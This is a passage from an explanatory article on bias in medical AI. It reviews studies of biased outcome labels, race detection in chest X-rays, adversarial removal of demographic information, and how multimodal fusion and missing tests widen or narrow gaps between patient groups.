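It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to prejudice. The "fear and disgust" list includes "abnormal", "adverse" and "distress", which are ordinary words in a medical note. Bilotta and colleagues adjusted for age but not for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients' notes could contain more of these words for good reason. They asked 27 clinicians whether the word lists could reveal bias, and negative adjectives scored 8.6 out of 10. But they asked the clinicians to suppose that doctors used such words more for Black or Latino patients. The answers therefore show that clinicians would consider such a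 pattern biased, but not that prejudice caused the pattern in these notes.

The notes varied more between doctors than between patients. For negative adjectives, the variance between doctors was six times the variance between patients (0.12 against 0.02). A model trained on a few clinics' notes could easily learn the habits of particular doctors.

Bilotta and colleagues recorded patients' sex but left it out of their analysis, and they collected no measure of income. The notes they studied also predate the language models that now draft notes for some doctors. These models could reduce such differences or spread them further.

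### What counts as the outcome

The choice of label can do more harm than any single error in the record because it affects every patient. The best-known case is the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a type US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year.

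The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

The algorithm's cost predictions were roughly calibrated across groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients, and across the range of scores they had worse diabetes, blood pressure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately would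 understate Black patients' needs.

To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The model trained on chronic illnesses was worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. This drop matters much less if the programme is meant to help the sickest people than if it is meant to save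 money.

Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the programme. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 29.2% if it had chosen the patients with the most chronic illnesses.

The study probably misses some of the problem. It covered only patients with commercial insurance or Medicare, not people on Medicaid or without insurance. A count of chronic illnesses also includes only diagnosed illnesses, so it can understate the needs of people who rarely see a doctor.

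In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a US health research foundation, Obermeyer said that many algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias. KFF's 2026 podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* discusses the industry's progress since then.

### Three kinds of disparity

Biased data can look the same on paper even when the causes are different. Jones and colleagues sort the causes into three kinds. They start from an image that contains signs of disease and signs of the patient's group, such as breast tissue or skin colour. A dataset is unbiased, in their sense, if the signs of group add nothing once the signs of disease are known:

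P(label | signs of disease, signs of group) = P(label | signs of disease)

The equation fails if the patient's group is linked to how common the disease is in the data (prevalence), how the disease looks (presentation) or how people label it (annotation). A link of any of these kinds may or may not be one the model should learn.

| Disparity | What differs between groups | A difference the model should learn | A difference it should not learn |
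| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | How common the disease is in the data | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to skin clinics distorts how common skin cancer appears in each racial group |
| Presentation | How the same disease looks | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast density differs | Clinics in one area refer patients for ultrasound later, so their disease looks more advanced |
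| Annotation | How people or software label the same signs | Doctors consider a patient's age when they diagnose osteoporosis from a CT scan | Software that labels X-rays from reports makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

Jones and colleagues suggest distinguishing differences caused by bias from other differences by imagining the model in a setting free of bias and asking whether the difference would remain. For example, older people would still have more Alzheimer's disease, but patients in one district would no longer wait longer for a scan. Judging some cases requires a medical ethicist as well as a statistician.

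If the difference should stay, ordinary training is usually the right approach, and giving the model the patient's age or sex may even help. A model that could not use age would predict Alzheimer's disease less accurately for no good reason. Equal performance for both sexes would not be a sensible goal in the breast cancer example either, because the disease may be harder to see in one sex.

If the difference should not be there, the remedy depends on its cause:

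- For prevalence, developers can collect data on the missing patients, rebalance the groups in training or stop the model from using signs of group.
- For presentation, Jones and colleagues know of no general fix except better data. In the ultrasound example, that would mean scans from the same stage of disease in every area.
- For annotation, someone may have to relabel the data by one consistent standard. Until then, even the test results are hard to interpret, because the labels in the test set are wrong too.

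The cost algorithm shows an annotation disparity, since equally ill patients got different labels. Hiding race from the model, the usual remedy for an unfair prevalence disparity, would have achieved nothing because the algorithm never received race. Oximeter readings create a presentation disparity when they are model inputs, because the same lack of oxygen looks different in different patients. They also create an annotation disparity when they are used to diagnose sleep apnoea.

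Wrong labels harm some models more than others. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a quarter of the ill patients in one group as healthy and trained models on the altered data, for eleven combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. Accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group when the groups were easy to tell apart in the images, as with men and women in chest X-rays, but did not fall significantly when they were hard to tell apart, as with men and women in retinal photographs. Researchers disagree about how much of the underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found in chest X-ray models label errors explain.

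### "No fair lunch"

Jones and colleagues argue that developers cannot, in general, identify the three kinds of disparity from the data alone. They call this problem "no fair lunch", after the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning method works best in every situation. Any measure of bias, and any method of removing it, rests on assumptions about what caused the data and which causes are acceptable.

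Suppose a skin clinic's records show cancer in 20% of biopsies from richer patients and 10% from poorer ones. Richer patients may have more cancer because they spent more holidays in the sun. Or cancer may be equally common in both groups, but many poorer patients who have it never reach the clinic. Both explanations fit the records exactly, but they call for opposite responses.

If the difference in recorded cancer rates between rich and poor patients reflects a real difference in disease, the model should use it, and a sensible audit would check whether the model finds the same share of cancers in both groups. Demographic parity, which requires the model to flag equal shares of rich and poor patients, would make it less accurate. If the recorded difference comes from access to care, the model will underestimate poorer patients' risk wherever access is better, and demographic parity is then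 a more reasonable requirement. The clinic's records alone are not enough to determine which audit to use.

This argument about what a single dataset can prove is convincing, but people can often check the assumptions by measuring something else. Sjoding and colleagues used arterial blood to check the oximeters, and Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results to check whether cost reflected health need. In the skin example, a survey that examined people at home would help. No measurement can settle the ethical question of whether a model *should* use a real difference between rich and poor.

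### Does adding data close the gaps?

Collecting more data, the most common advice for a biased model, cannot correct a bad label. More years of insurance claims would only have made the cost algorithm better at predicting cost. More data is more likely to help when the dataset includes too few patients from a group, but the result still depends on where the new records come from.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group at the first hospital. The sizes of these groups varied widely between hospitals. At one hospital 53% of patients were Black, compared with 1.7% (42 of 2,529) at another.

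Adding the same data often helped one group and hurt another. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for Black and white patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients listed as "other". Choosing sources with a larger share of the target group, more patients from it, or patients who most resembled those at the first hospital did not reliably help that group.

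Tan and colleagues also tried calibrating the models afterwards, using 200 held-out patients. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source.

| Source added | Black | Other | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best, without calibration | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best, with calibration | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median, without calibration | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
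| Median, with calibration | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst, without calibration | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, with calibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

They conclude that choosing data carefully and then calibrating generally works best. Their figures support this consistently only for white patients, who gained from calibration in all three cases. With the worst source, calibration made things worse for everyone else. One possible reason is that white patients were the majority at most of the hospitals, so the 200 patients used for calibration were probably mostly white.

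The new data was more likely to help when it brought the share of patients the model flags closer to the share who have the outcome. This link is partly arithmetic. If a model flags 5% of a group and 15% have the outcome, at least 10% of its predictions for that group must be wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Developers can still use the link as a check before merging data from two hospitals, provided they have reliable outcome data for the group.

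Some of the swings are probably noise. In a second experiment, which predicted deaths in hospital using MIMIC-IV, adding emergency admissions to urgent ones lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points and raised it for white patients by 1.6 points. But the urgent group contained only 17 Black patients, so a single patient could change that group's accuracy by almost 6 points. The study, which covers only race, is good evidence that more data does not reliably help every group, but much weaker evidence about which group a particular addition will harm.

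Developers can generate artificial images instead of collecting real ones. *CIPHER* (Jia, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways a patient's group can affect an image, and generates images to counter each. For example, the software can change a patient's apparent sex while keeping the disease the same, or add a disease to an image of a healthy patient. The researchers compared this with the common method of generating images based on disease alone.

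On skin images, the combined approach cut the largest AUROC gap by 47% for sex and 62% for skin tone, but by only 9% for age. Average AUROC rose by 0.027, so the narrower gaps did not come from a general loss of accuracy. On chest X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training images, using only one type of artificial image often raised average AUROC without reliably narrowing the gaps, while the combination cut the racial gap by 44%. These results are promising for groups with too few images, but the generator is trained on the same hospital records as the diagnostic model, so it has to extrapolate what a disease looks like in patients whom doctors rarely scanned.

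## Whether a model that can detect race or sex uses it to diagnose

Errors in medical records often affect one group of patients more than another. A model given only X-rays can reproduce this pattern if the images reveal which group a patient belongs to. Neural networks can detect race and sex from chest X-rays alone. But a network that can detect a patient's race does not necessarily use it to diagnose, and using it is not always harmful.

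### Detecting race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from images alone, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. On chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and Emory University in Atlanta, the networks recognised Black patients with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99. On X-rays from a hospital that had supplied no training images, they scored 0.96 to 0.98. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

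The researchers then tested several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUROC for race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body size | Predict race from body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from the disease labels alone | At most 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Use only X-rays labelled "no finding" | 0.94 |
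| Denser bones | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Several factors together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |

None of these factors comes close to explaining the result. The researchers also could not trace the information to any one part of the image. Prediction was usually almost as good from a ninth of the X-ray as from the whole, and it was still better than chance when they shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels. It also worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

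The source of the racial signal could still be technical. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues found in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023) that race can be predicted from the number of pixels at each brightness level, without any anatomy. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links part of the effect to how staff take the images, and reports that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias. *RadDiff* (2026), which uses software to describe in words how two sets of images differ, also attributes most race prediction to non-biological factors.

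Gichoya and colleagues' networks worked across hospitals, so habits peculiar to one hospital cannot fully explain their performance. But hospitals may share habits such as using portable machines for the sickest patients. Performance also depends on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race poorly, apparently by relying on other characteristics that differ between racial groups, and did even worse at a second institution.

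Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without images. This matters for privacy as well as fairness.

### Encoding, use and harm

Gichoya and colleagues state that they did not establish any new differences in performance between racial groups, but they write that models that can detect race "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes by race. Their experiments do not show this, because they mostly tested networks trained to predict race, not disease. The argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

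| Claim | Evidence needed |
| --- | --- |
| The disease model's features contain information about race | Another model can predict race from those features |
| The diagnosis depends on that information | Predictions change when researchers remove or vary it |
| The dependence harms a group | The group's errors change with the amount of information |

Demographic encoding means that a model's internal features can be used to predict a patient's race, sex or age. To test for it, researchers freeze a trained disease model, replace its last layer and train the new one to predict race from the same features.

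In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran the test on four networks using CheXpert images and showed that a positive result can mean little.

| Network | AUROC for race |
| --- | --- |
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 to 0.80 |
| Disease model trained only on white patients | 0.77 to 0.79 |
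| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Untrained network with random settings | 0.67 to 0.75 |

The network trained on photographs had never seen an X-ray, so it could not have learned to use race in diagnosis, but its features revealed race about as well as the disease model's. The same features can serve unrelated purposes. For example, one weighting of the brightness and texture of the lungs could indicate fluid while another indicates race. A model can use race only if its features encode it, but finding race in the features does not prove that the model uses it to diagnose.

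Models also differ in how strongly they encode race and sex. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compared a foundation model, a general-purpose network meant for many tasks, with a model trained on CheXpert, and found that the foundation model's features differed more between sexes and racial groups. CheXzero, a vision-language model, also encodes race, and Yang and colleagues found that it predicted demographic details much better than radiologists did.

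### Testing whether the diagnosis depends on race

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both how much models encode patient characteristics and how much the same models use them. They took frozen features for 230,697 MIMIC X-rays and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a given characteristic. For race, this roughly means subtracting the average difference between Black and white patients' features. They then retrained the last layer to predict ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and measured how far AUROC fell.

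| Characteristic | AUROC for predicting it from the features | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to detect, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure made the most difference, which makes sense because heart failure causes several of the findings. Removing age lowered AUROC by 0.012.

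The gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUROC averaged 0.071 across six models. It was 0.070 after the researchers removed race, so a simple dependence on race probably did not cause the gap. Part of the gap may be chance, since comparing the highest and lowest of four groups exaggerates differences when some groups are small.

The method's main limitation is that it removes only linear information. A more flexible network could still detect race in the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.91, and a fully retrained disease model might use that information. AUROC can also miss effects that matter to patients, as it did in Zink and colleagues' cancer model. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against a large, simple dependence on race in these models, but weaker evidence against a subtle one.

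### Testing whether the dependence does harm

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. For example, *Drop the shortcuts* cites research suggesting that models for detecting COVID-19 may have relied on markers printed on the X-rays. Race, sex or age can also be shortcuts.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, devised a test for whether a shortcut makes a model unfair. They gave a disease model a second output that predicts age or race. During training, they could strengthen this output's influence to make the model's features encode more about that characteristic, or reverse it to make them encode less. They trained 125 versions of the chest X-ray model for each task and checked whether the versions that encoded more also had larger differences in error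 rates.

In the table below, a positive correlation means that more encoding went with more unfairness.

| Task | Characteristic | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Same, after making ill patients 11 years older on average than the others | Age | 0.67 |
| Same, after balancing the ages | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
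| Acne | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The result for enlarged hearts is some of the best evidence that a chest X-ray model used race in a harmful way. Some versions that encoded less about race were fairer and just as accurate, so the original model's unfairness was avoidable.

The experiment with fluid around the lungs shows that measuring how strongly a model encodes age is not enough to tell whether it uses age to diagnose. Brown and colleagues compared versions of the model that encoded age about equally strongly, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years in predicting age. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in the versions trained on balanced data, compared with 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

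It would be safer to call the acne test inconclusive. Patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and the model was much worse at finding acne in older people. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause, but the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 they counted as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs.

Brown and colleagues' finding on race is compatible with Kim and colleagues' near-zero result, because a model could pass one study's test and fail the other's. Brown and colleagues retrained the whole network and compared error rates at a threshold, whereas Kim and colleagues left the features frozen and compared AUROC.

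### How easily the groups can be told apart

Whether a model repeats an error in its training labels for one group or spreads it across everyone depends partly on how easily it can recognise the group. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, call this subgroup separability. They start from a standard rule of probability, in which x is the image, y the label and a the patient's group:

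p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The prediction for an image is an average of the predictions for each group, weighted by how likely the image is to come from that group. Separability concerns these weights, p(a | x).

For example, suppose that 60% of patients with a certain faint shadow on their X-ray have heart failure, whether they are men or women. The training records wrongly label a quarter of the ill women as healthy, so they show heart failure in 60% of these men but only 45% of these women. A model that can recognise sex perfectly will predict 60% for men and 45% for women. If it cannot recognise sex at all, and half the patients are women, it will predict the same risk for everyone:

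0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%

At a 50% threshold, the model that recognises sex misses the ill women with this shadow, while the model that cannot recognise sex flags everyone who has it. At a 55% threshold, the model that cannot recognise sex misses both the ill women and the ill men with the shadow, so an audit that looked only for gaps between men and women would find nothing wrong with it.

Separability varies widely in practice. Jones and colleagues measured it by training networks to assign images to one of two groups.

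| Images | Characteristic | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal photographs | Sex | 0.642 |
| Retinal photographs | Age (under 60 or older) | 0.812 |
| Skin images | Sex | 0.723 |
| Skin images | Age (under 60 or older) | 0.803 |
| Skin images | Skin tone (lighter or darker) | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays | Age (under 60 or older) | 0.920 to 0.930 |
| Chest X-rays | Race (white or non-white) | 0.936 to 0.951 |
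| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.980 to 0.986 |

This study was also the first to report the relabelling experiment that Jones and Glocker describe. Where separability was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly, probably because patients in the mislabelled group benefited from the correct labels of similar-looking patients in the other group. Above 0.9, accuracy fell mainly for the mislabelled group.

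The one exception was that accuracy also fell significantly for men when the researchers mislabelled women in MIMIC. They suggest that the model learned a separate rule for each sex, which left it with fewer examples for each rule.

The models trained on wrong labels also encoded more information about a patient's group when the images contained more of it. The models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship. This suggests that the first set of models learned about group membership because it helped them predict the wrong labels.

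The results fit the theory, but all the combinations with separability above 0.9 were chest X-ray tasks, while those below it used skin or eye images. The datasets also differed in size and disease, so the results don't establish 0.9 as a general safety limit.

### Removing demographic information

If a model uses race as a shortcut, an obvious response is to make race undetectable in its features. The usual method is adversarial removal, in which two parts of the system work against each other. One part predicts disease from the features, and another, the adversary, tries to predict race from them. Training improves the adversary's guesses while adjusting the features to make its task harder. The feature network and disease predictor therefore minimise

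disease error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much weight to give to hiding race. In the ideal case, the features still show disease but the adversary can do no better than chance.

Gichoya and colleagues doubted that such methods could work in medical imaging because information about race is hard to isolate. Brown and colleagues reduced it, but doing so makes predictions worse when the information is useful for them. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that removing the information cannot improve a model when the test data follow the same pattern as the training data.

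The proof separates an image into signs of disease and signs of group, and asks for two things:

- **Effectiveness:** removal takes out group information that an ordinary model would have encoded.
- **Harmlessness:** the remaining features predict the test labels as well as the full image would.

The proof assumes that an ordinary model encodes group information only if it helps predict the training labels. Removing that information can therefore be effective only if, in the training data, signs of a patient's group help predict the label even when the signs of disease are known. It is harmless only if signs of group add nothing to the prediction in the test data. These conditions cannot both be true if the training and test data follow the same pattern.

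In the heart failure example, removing information about sex makes the model predict 52.5% for everyone instead of 60% for men and 45% for women. If the hospital's future records also miss a quarter of the ill women, the new predictions will match those records less well. Measured against the patients' true risk of 60%, the error for women falls from 15 points to 7.5, but the error for men rises from zero to 7.5, so the change spreads the labelling error across both groups without correcting it.

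Real networks do not fully satisfy the proof's assumption. Glocker and colleagues found information about race even in an untrained network, where it could not have been useful for diagnosis. Removing unused information might do no harm, but it would achieve little. Jones and colleagues tested adversarial removal on eleven combinations of dataset and characteristic. When the training and test data matched, accuracy stayed about the same or fell for both groups.

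### What happens at a new hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a result in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that seems at first to contradict this proof. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC chest X-rays, using six training methods and four diagnostic tasks, and tested them on five other datasets. Models that encoded less demographic information were often fairer on the new data.

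In the first tests, on other MIMIC patients, models that encoded demographics more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in missed disease, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in five reported examples. These correlations do not prove that encoding caused the gaps, because the models also differed in other ways. Several methods narrowed the gaps with little loss of AUROC. For predicting "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

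A model's fairness at the original hospital was a poor predictor of its fairness elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and characteristic, models that were fairer on MIMIC tended to be less fair on the other datasets. In a separate test, a model trained on CheXpert to predict "no finding" underdiagnosed men and women about equally at Stanford. On MIMIC, its underdiagnosis rates were higher than at Stanford, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

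Yang and colleagues then looked for the best way to choose among models with good overall accuracy, using only data from the original hospital. Across 42 tests on new data, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps than choosing the one with the smallest gap on MIMIC. Adversarial removal gave the smallest average gap of the six training methods.

This evidence is better for age and sex than for race. Of the five new datasets, only CheXpert records race, so at most 8 of the 42 tests could have involved race.

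The study and the proof are compatible. The proof applies when new patients resemble those in the training data, but Yang and colleagues tested the models on patients from other hospitals, where a link between a patient's group and the label might have changed.

Suppose one hospital receives unusually sick older patients from nearby care homes. A faint shadow on an X-ray is then more likely to mean heart failure in its older patients than in its younger ones, and a model that uses age will be more accurate there. At a hospital that doesn't receive such patients, the same model would overestimate older patients' risk, and removing age could help.

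The proof concerns how well the features predict the label, while Yang and colleagues mainly compared gaps in error rates. Those gaps can also shrink because the model gets worse for the group it served better, as Yang and colleagues warn.

### When removal is justified

The case for adversarial removal is strongest when a model relies on a link between group and disease that will probably be absent in the hospitals using the model. The type of bias also matters. Jones and colleagues also trained models on deliberately biased data and tested them on data without that bias. Removal helped the disadvantaged group when its images had been altered (a presentation disparity) and the groups were easy to tell apart. It helped little when the bias was in how common the disease was or how people labelled it. When the groups were hard to tell apart, removal made diagnosis worse for both, probably because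 it also removed signs of disease.

Removing information about a characteristic is a poor choice when that characteristic affects the disease, as age does in Alzheimer's disease. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model should rely on it only as much as its true effect on the disease justifies. This is sensible, but developers rarely know how large that effect is, especially for race, which may influence disease through income or access to care.

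Other remedies may be simpler. When Brown and colleagues balanced the ages of patients with and without fluid around the lungs, the models became fairer and average AUROC hardly changed (0.883 compared with 0.882). *Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images also improved fairness and made race harder to detect.

In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, who co-led the 2024 study with Yang, advises hospitals to train models on their own data if they have enough. This avoids relying on another hospital's patterns, but it does not correct errors in the hospital's own labels.

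## How combining data types and missing tests changes subgroup gaps

Most of the models in the previous section took a single input, usually an X-ray. A multimodal model takes several, and each extra data type can widen or narrow gaps between patient groups. The effect depends on which patients have that kind of data, how much the model learns from it, what it reveals about a patient's group, and whether it makes up for errors in the other data.

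### Unequal access to tests

Suppose a model finds 90% of ill patients who have had a scan and 70% of ill patients who have not. These rates are the same for insured and uninsured patients. But 90% of the ill insured patients have a scan, compared with 60% of the ill uninsured patients. The model's sensitivity in each group is then:

Insured: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.88

Uninsured: 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.82

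The model misses 12% of insured patients who are ill and 18% of uninsured patients who are ill, although it is equally accurate for both groups among patients with scans and among patients without them. An audit of only the patients with scans would find no gap. Many research datasets have the same problem because they include only patients who had the scan.

The gap is the difference in scan rates multiplied by the benefit of a scan, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or 6 points, so a better scan network can widen it. If sensitivity with a scan rose to 95%, the overall sensitivities would be 92.5% and 85%. Both groups would gain, but the gap would grow to 7.5 points. If developers instead raised sensitivity without a scan from 70% to 80%, the gap would shrink to 3 points. Giving both groups the same access to scans would remove it.

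Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three reasons why one group may lack tests more often than another:

- **Limited access.** Insurance, education and distance from a hospital all affect which tests people can get.
- **Guidelines based on other patients.** Women with heart failure more often report fatigue, while men more often report chest pain. A guideline based on men's symptoms may not prompt a heart ultrasound for a tired woman.
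- **Doctors' expectations.** Doctors often order a test only when they expect it to show something. For example, general practitioners are more likely to record a patient's weight if the patient is underweight or overweight.

The reason a test is missing matters because its absence can help predict the patient's outcome. Jeanselme and colleagues cite research in which the presence of a test in the record was more closely related to the outcome than the test result was. If doctors skip scans for insured patients who seem well, a model may learn that "no scan" means low risk. It would then underestimate the risk of an uninsured patient who needed a scan and could not afford one.

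Missing data can also make a data type look less useful than it is. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (2025) reports that adding images to text slightly lowered performance overall, but that images contributed much more among patients with complete data. Performance varied notably by race and age. Adding data types did not widen these differences overall, but an average over all patients could still hide a drop in performance for those without images.

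In *From classical machine learning to emerging foundation models*, a review of cancer models, Muneer, Waqas and colleagues (2026) call early fusion brittle when a data type is missing, because it needs a complete set of inputs. Late fusion can combine whichever predictions are available, so a patient without a scan still gets a prediction. But giving every patient a prediction doesn't ensure that the model works equally well for every group. The model in the example above gives everyone a prediction and still misses more disease in uninsured patients.

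### When one data type crowds out another

In intermediate fusion, all the networks train together to reduce one shared error. Suppose a model uses eye photographs and clinical notes, and the photograph network learns faster. Once the combined prediction is fairly good, little error remains to improve the note network, so it may stay poorly trained. This most harms patients whose disease is easier to recognise from the notes.

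The results in *MultiFair* (Zubair, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. The team trained models to detect glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, using a dataset of 10,000 patients, each with a retinal photograph and a clinical note. The table gives AUROC for one type of image network, a language model that read only the notes, and a simple combination of the two.

| Patients | Photograph only | Note only | Both |
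| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.823 | 0.871 | 0.828 |
| Asian | 0.845 | 0.937 | 0.830 |
| Black | 0.795 | 0.894 | 0.803 |
| White | 0.824 | 0.860 | 0.831 |

The combined model performed almost the same as a model without notes. Adding the photograph to the note lowered AUROC by 0.107 for Asian patients and 0.091 for Black patients, but by only 0.029 for White patients. AUROC fell most in the groups for which the note alone had worked best.

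Crowding out is a plausible explanation, though poorly chosen training settings could have a similar effect. With a different image network, the combination scored 0.892 overall, better than either input alone. Combining the same two data types can therefore help or harm patients, depending on how developers do it.

### When several data types reveal the same group

A model that can recognise a patient's group is more likely to reproduce errors in that group's labels (see the previous section). Adding data types can make the group easier to recognise, even if each type gives only a weak clue.

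In the earlier example, 60% of patients with a faint shadow on their X-ray have heart failure, but the records show it in only 45% of the women because doctors missed some cases. Suppose the rest of a woman's X-ray indicates that the patient is three times as likely to be female as male, and her blood values are an independent clue of the same strength. Together, the two clues indicate that the patient is nine times as likely to be female as male.

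| Clues the model uses | Probability that the patient is a woman | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 52.5% |
| X-ray | 75% | 48.8% |
| X-ray and blood values | 90% | 46.5% |

Her true risk is 60%, so each clue makes the prediction worse. Late fusion would limit the error here, because each model would use only its own clue and the average prediction would stay at 48.8%.

There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Researchers have predicted race from X-rays and from vital signs separately, but that does not prove that a fused diagnostic model combines the racial information in both. A proper test would add data types one at a time and measure both how well the model's features predict race and whether the gaps in error rates between racial groups grow.

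### When one data type corrects another

Extra data can also make up for a weakness in the original input. For example, an arterial blood test can reveal a lack of oxygen that a finger sensor missed. A model that uses both may therefore be fairer to Black patients than one that relies on the sensor, but only if doctors order the blood test.

*RadFusion* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an early study of fairness in fused models, found some support for this kind of correction. It released 1,837 chest CT scans from Stanford with the patients' health records. The task was to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Two radiologists labelled the scans by hand, which avoids the errors of software that labels scans from their reports.

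The researchers trained one model on the scans and another on the records, which included demographics, medication, diagnoses and laboratory results. The fused model averaged their two predictions, a simple form of late fusion. They tested all three models on 190 patients. The first two rows of the table cover all patients, and the other rows give the gap in sensitivity between two groups, in percentage points.

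| Measure | Scan only | Record only | Fused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.922 | 0.946 |
| Sensitivity | 56.4% | 80.0% | 88.2% |
| Gap between White patients and all others | 15.8 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Gap between women and men | 5.2 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| Gap between patients over 80 and the rest | 8.0 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

The scan model found 51.9% of clots in White patients and 67.7% in the other patients. Fusion raised these figures to 87.3% and 90.3%, narrowing the gap by improving detection in both groups, which is much better than narrowing it by making detection worse for the other patients.

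However, the record model had a smaller racial gap than the fusion model, and the scan model had a slightly smaller gap between the sexes. These differences are too small to mean much. Judging by the sensitivities, only 31 patients in the "other" racial group had a clot, so finding one more would raise that group's sensitivity by 3.2 points. The group also combined Black, Asian and Pacific Islander patients, who may have had quite different results.

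Zhou and colleagues concluded that fusion improved performance without introducing large gaps, which is a fair reading of their results. But every patient in the study had a CT scan, so the results don't cover people who never got one.

### Adding and hiding data types

*The Multimodal Paradox* (Sampath, Pratheesh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when developers add data types in training and when some are missing later. It used two datasets derived from MIMIC. Models predicted from the first, MIMIC-Eye, whether an emergency department would admit a patient, and from the second whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours. Software turned every data type, including X-rays and heart tracings, into text, and a language model extracted features from the text.

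Adding data types steadily improved overall performance on both datasets, but its effect on fairness varied. In MIMIC-Eye, the model predicted admission for different shares of White and non-White patients, and this gap grew as the researchers added data. The true positive rates first fell, then recovered when the model received diagnosis codes and arrival details.

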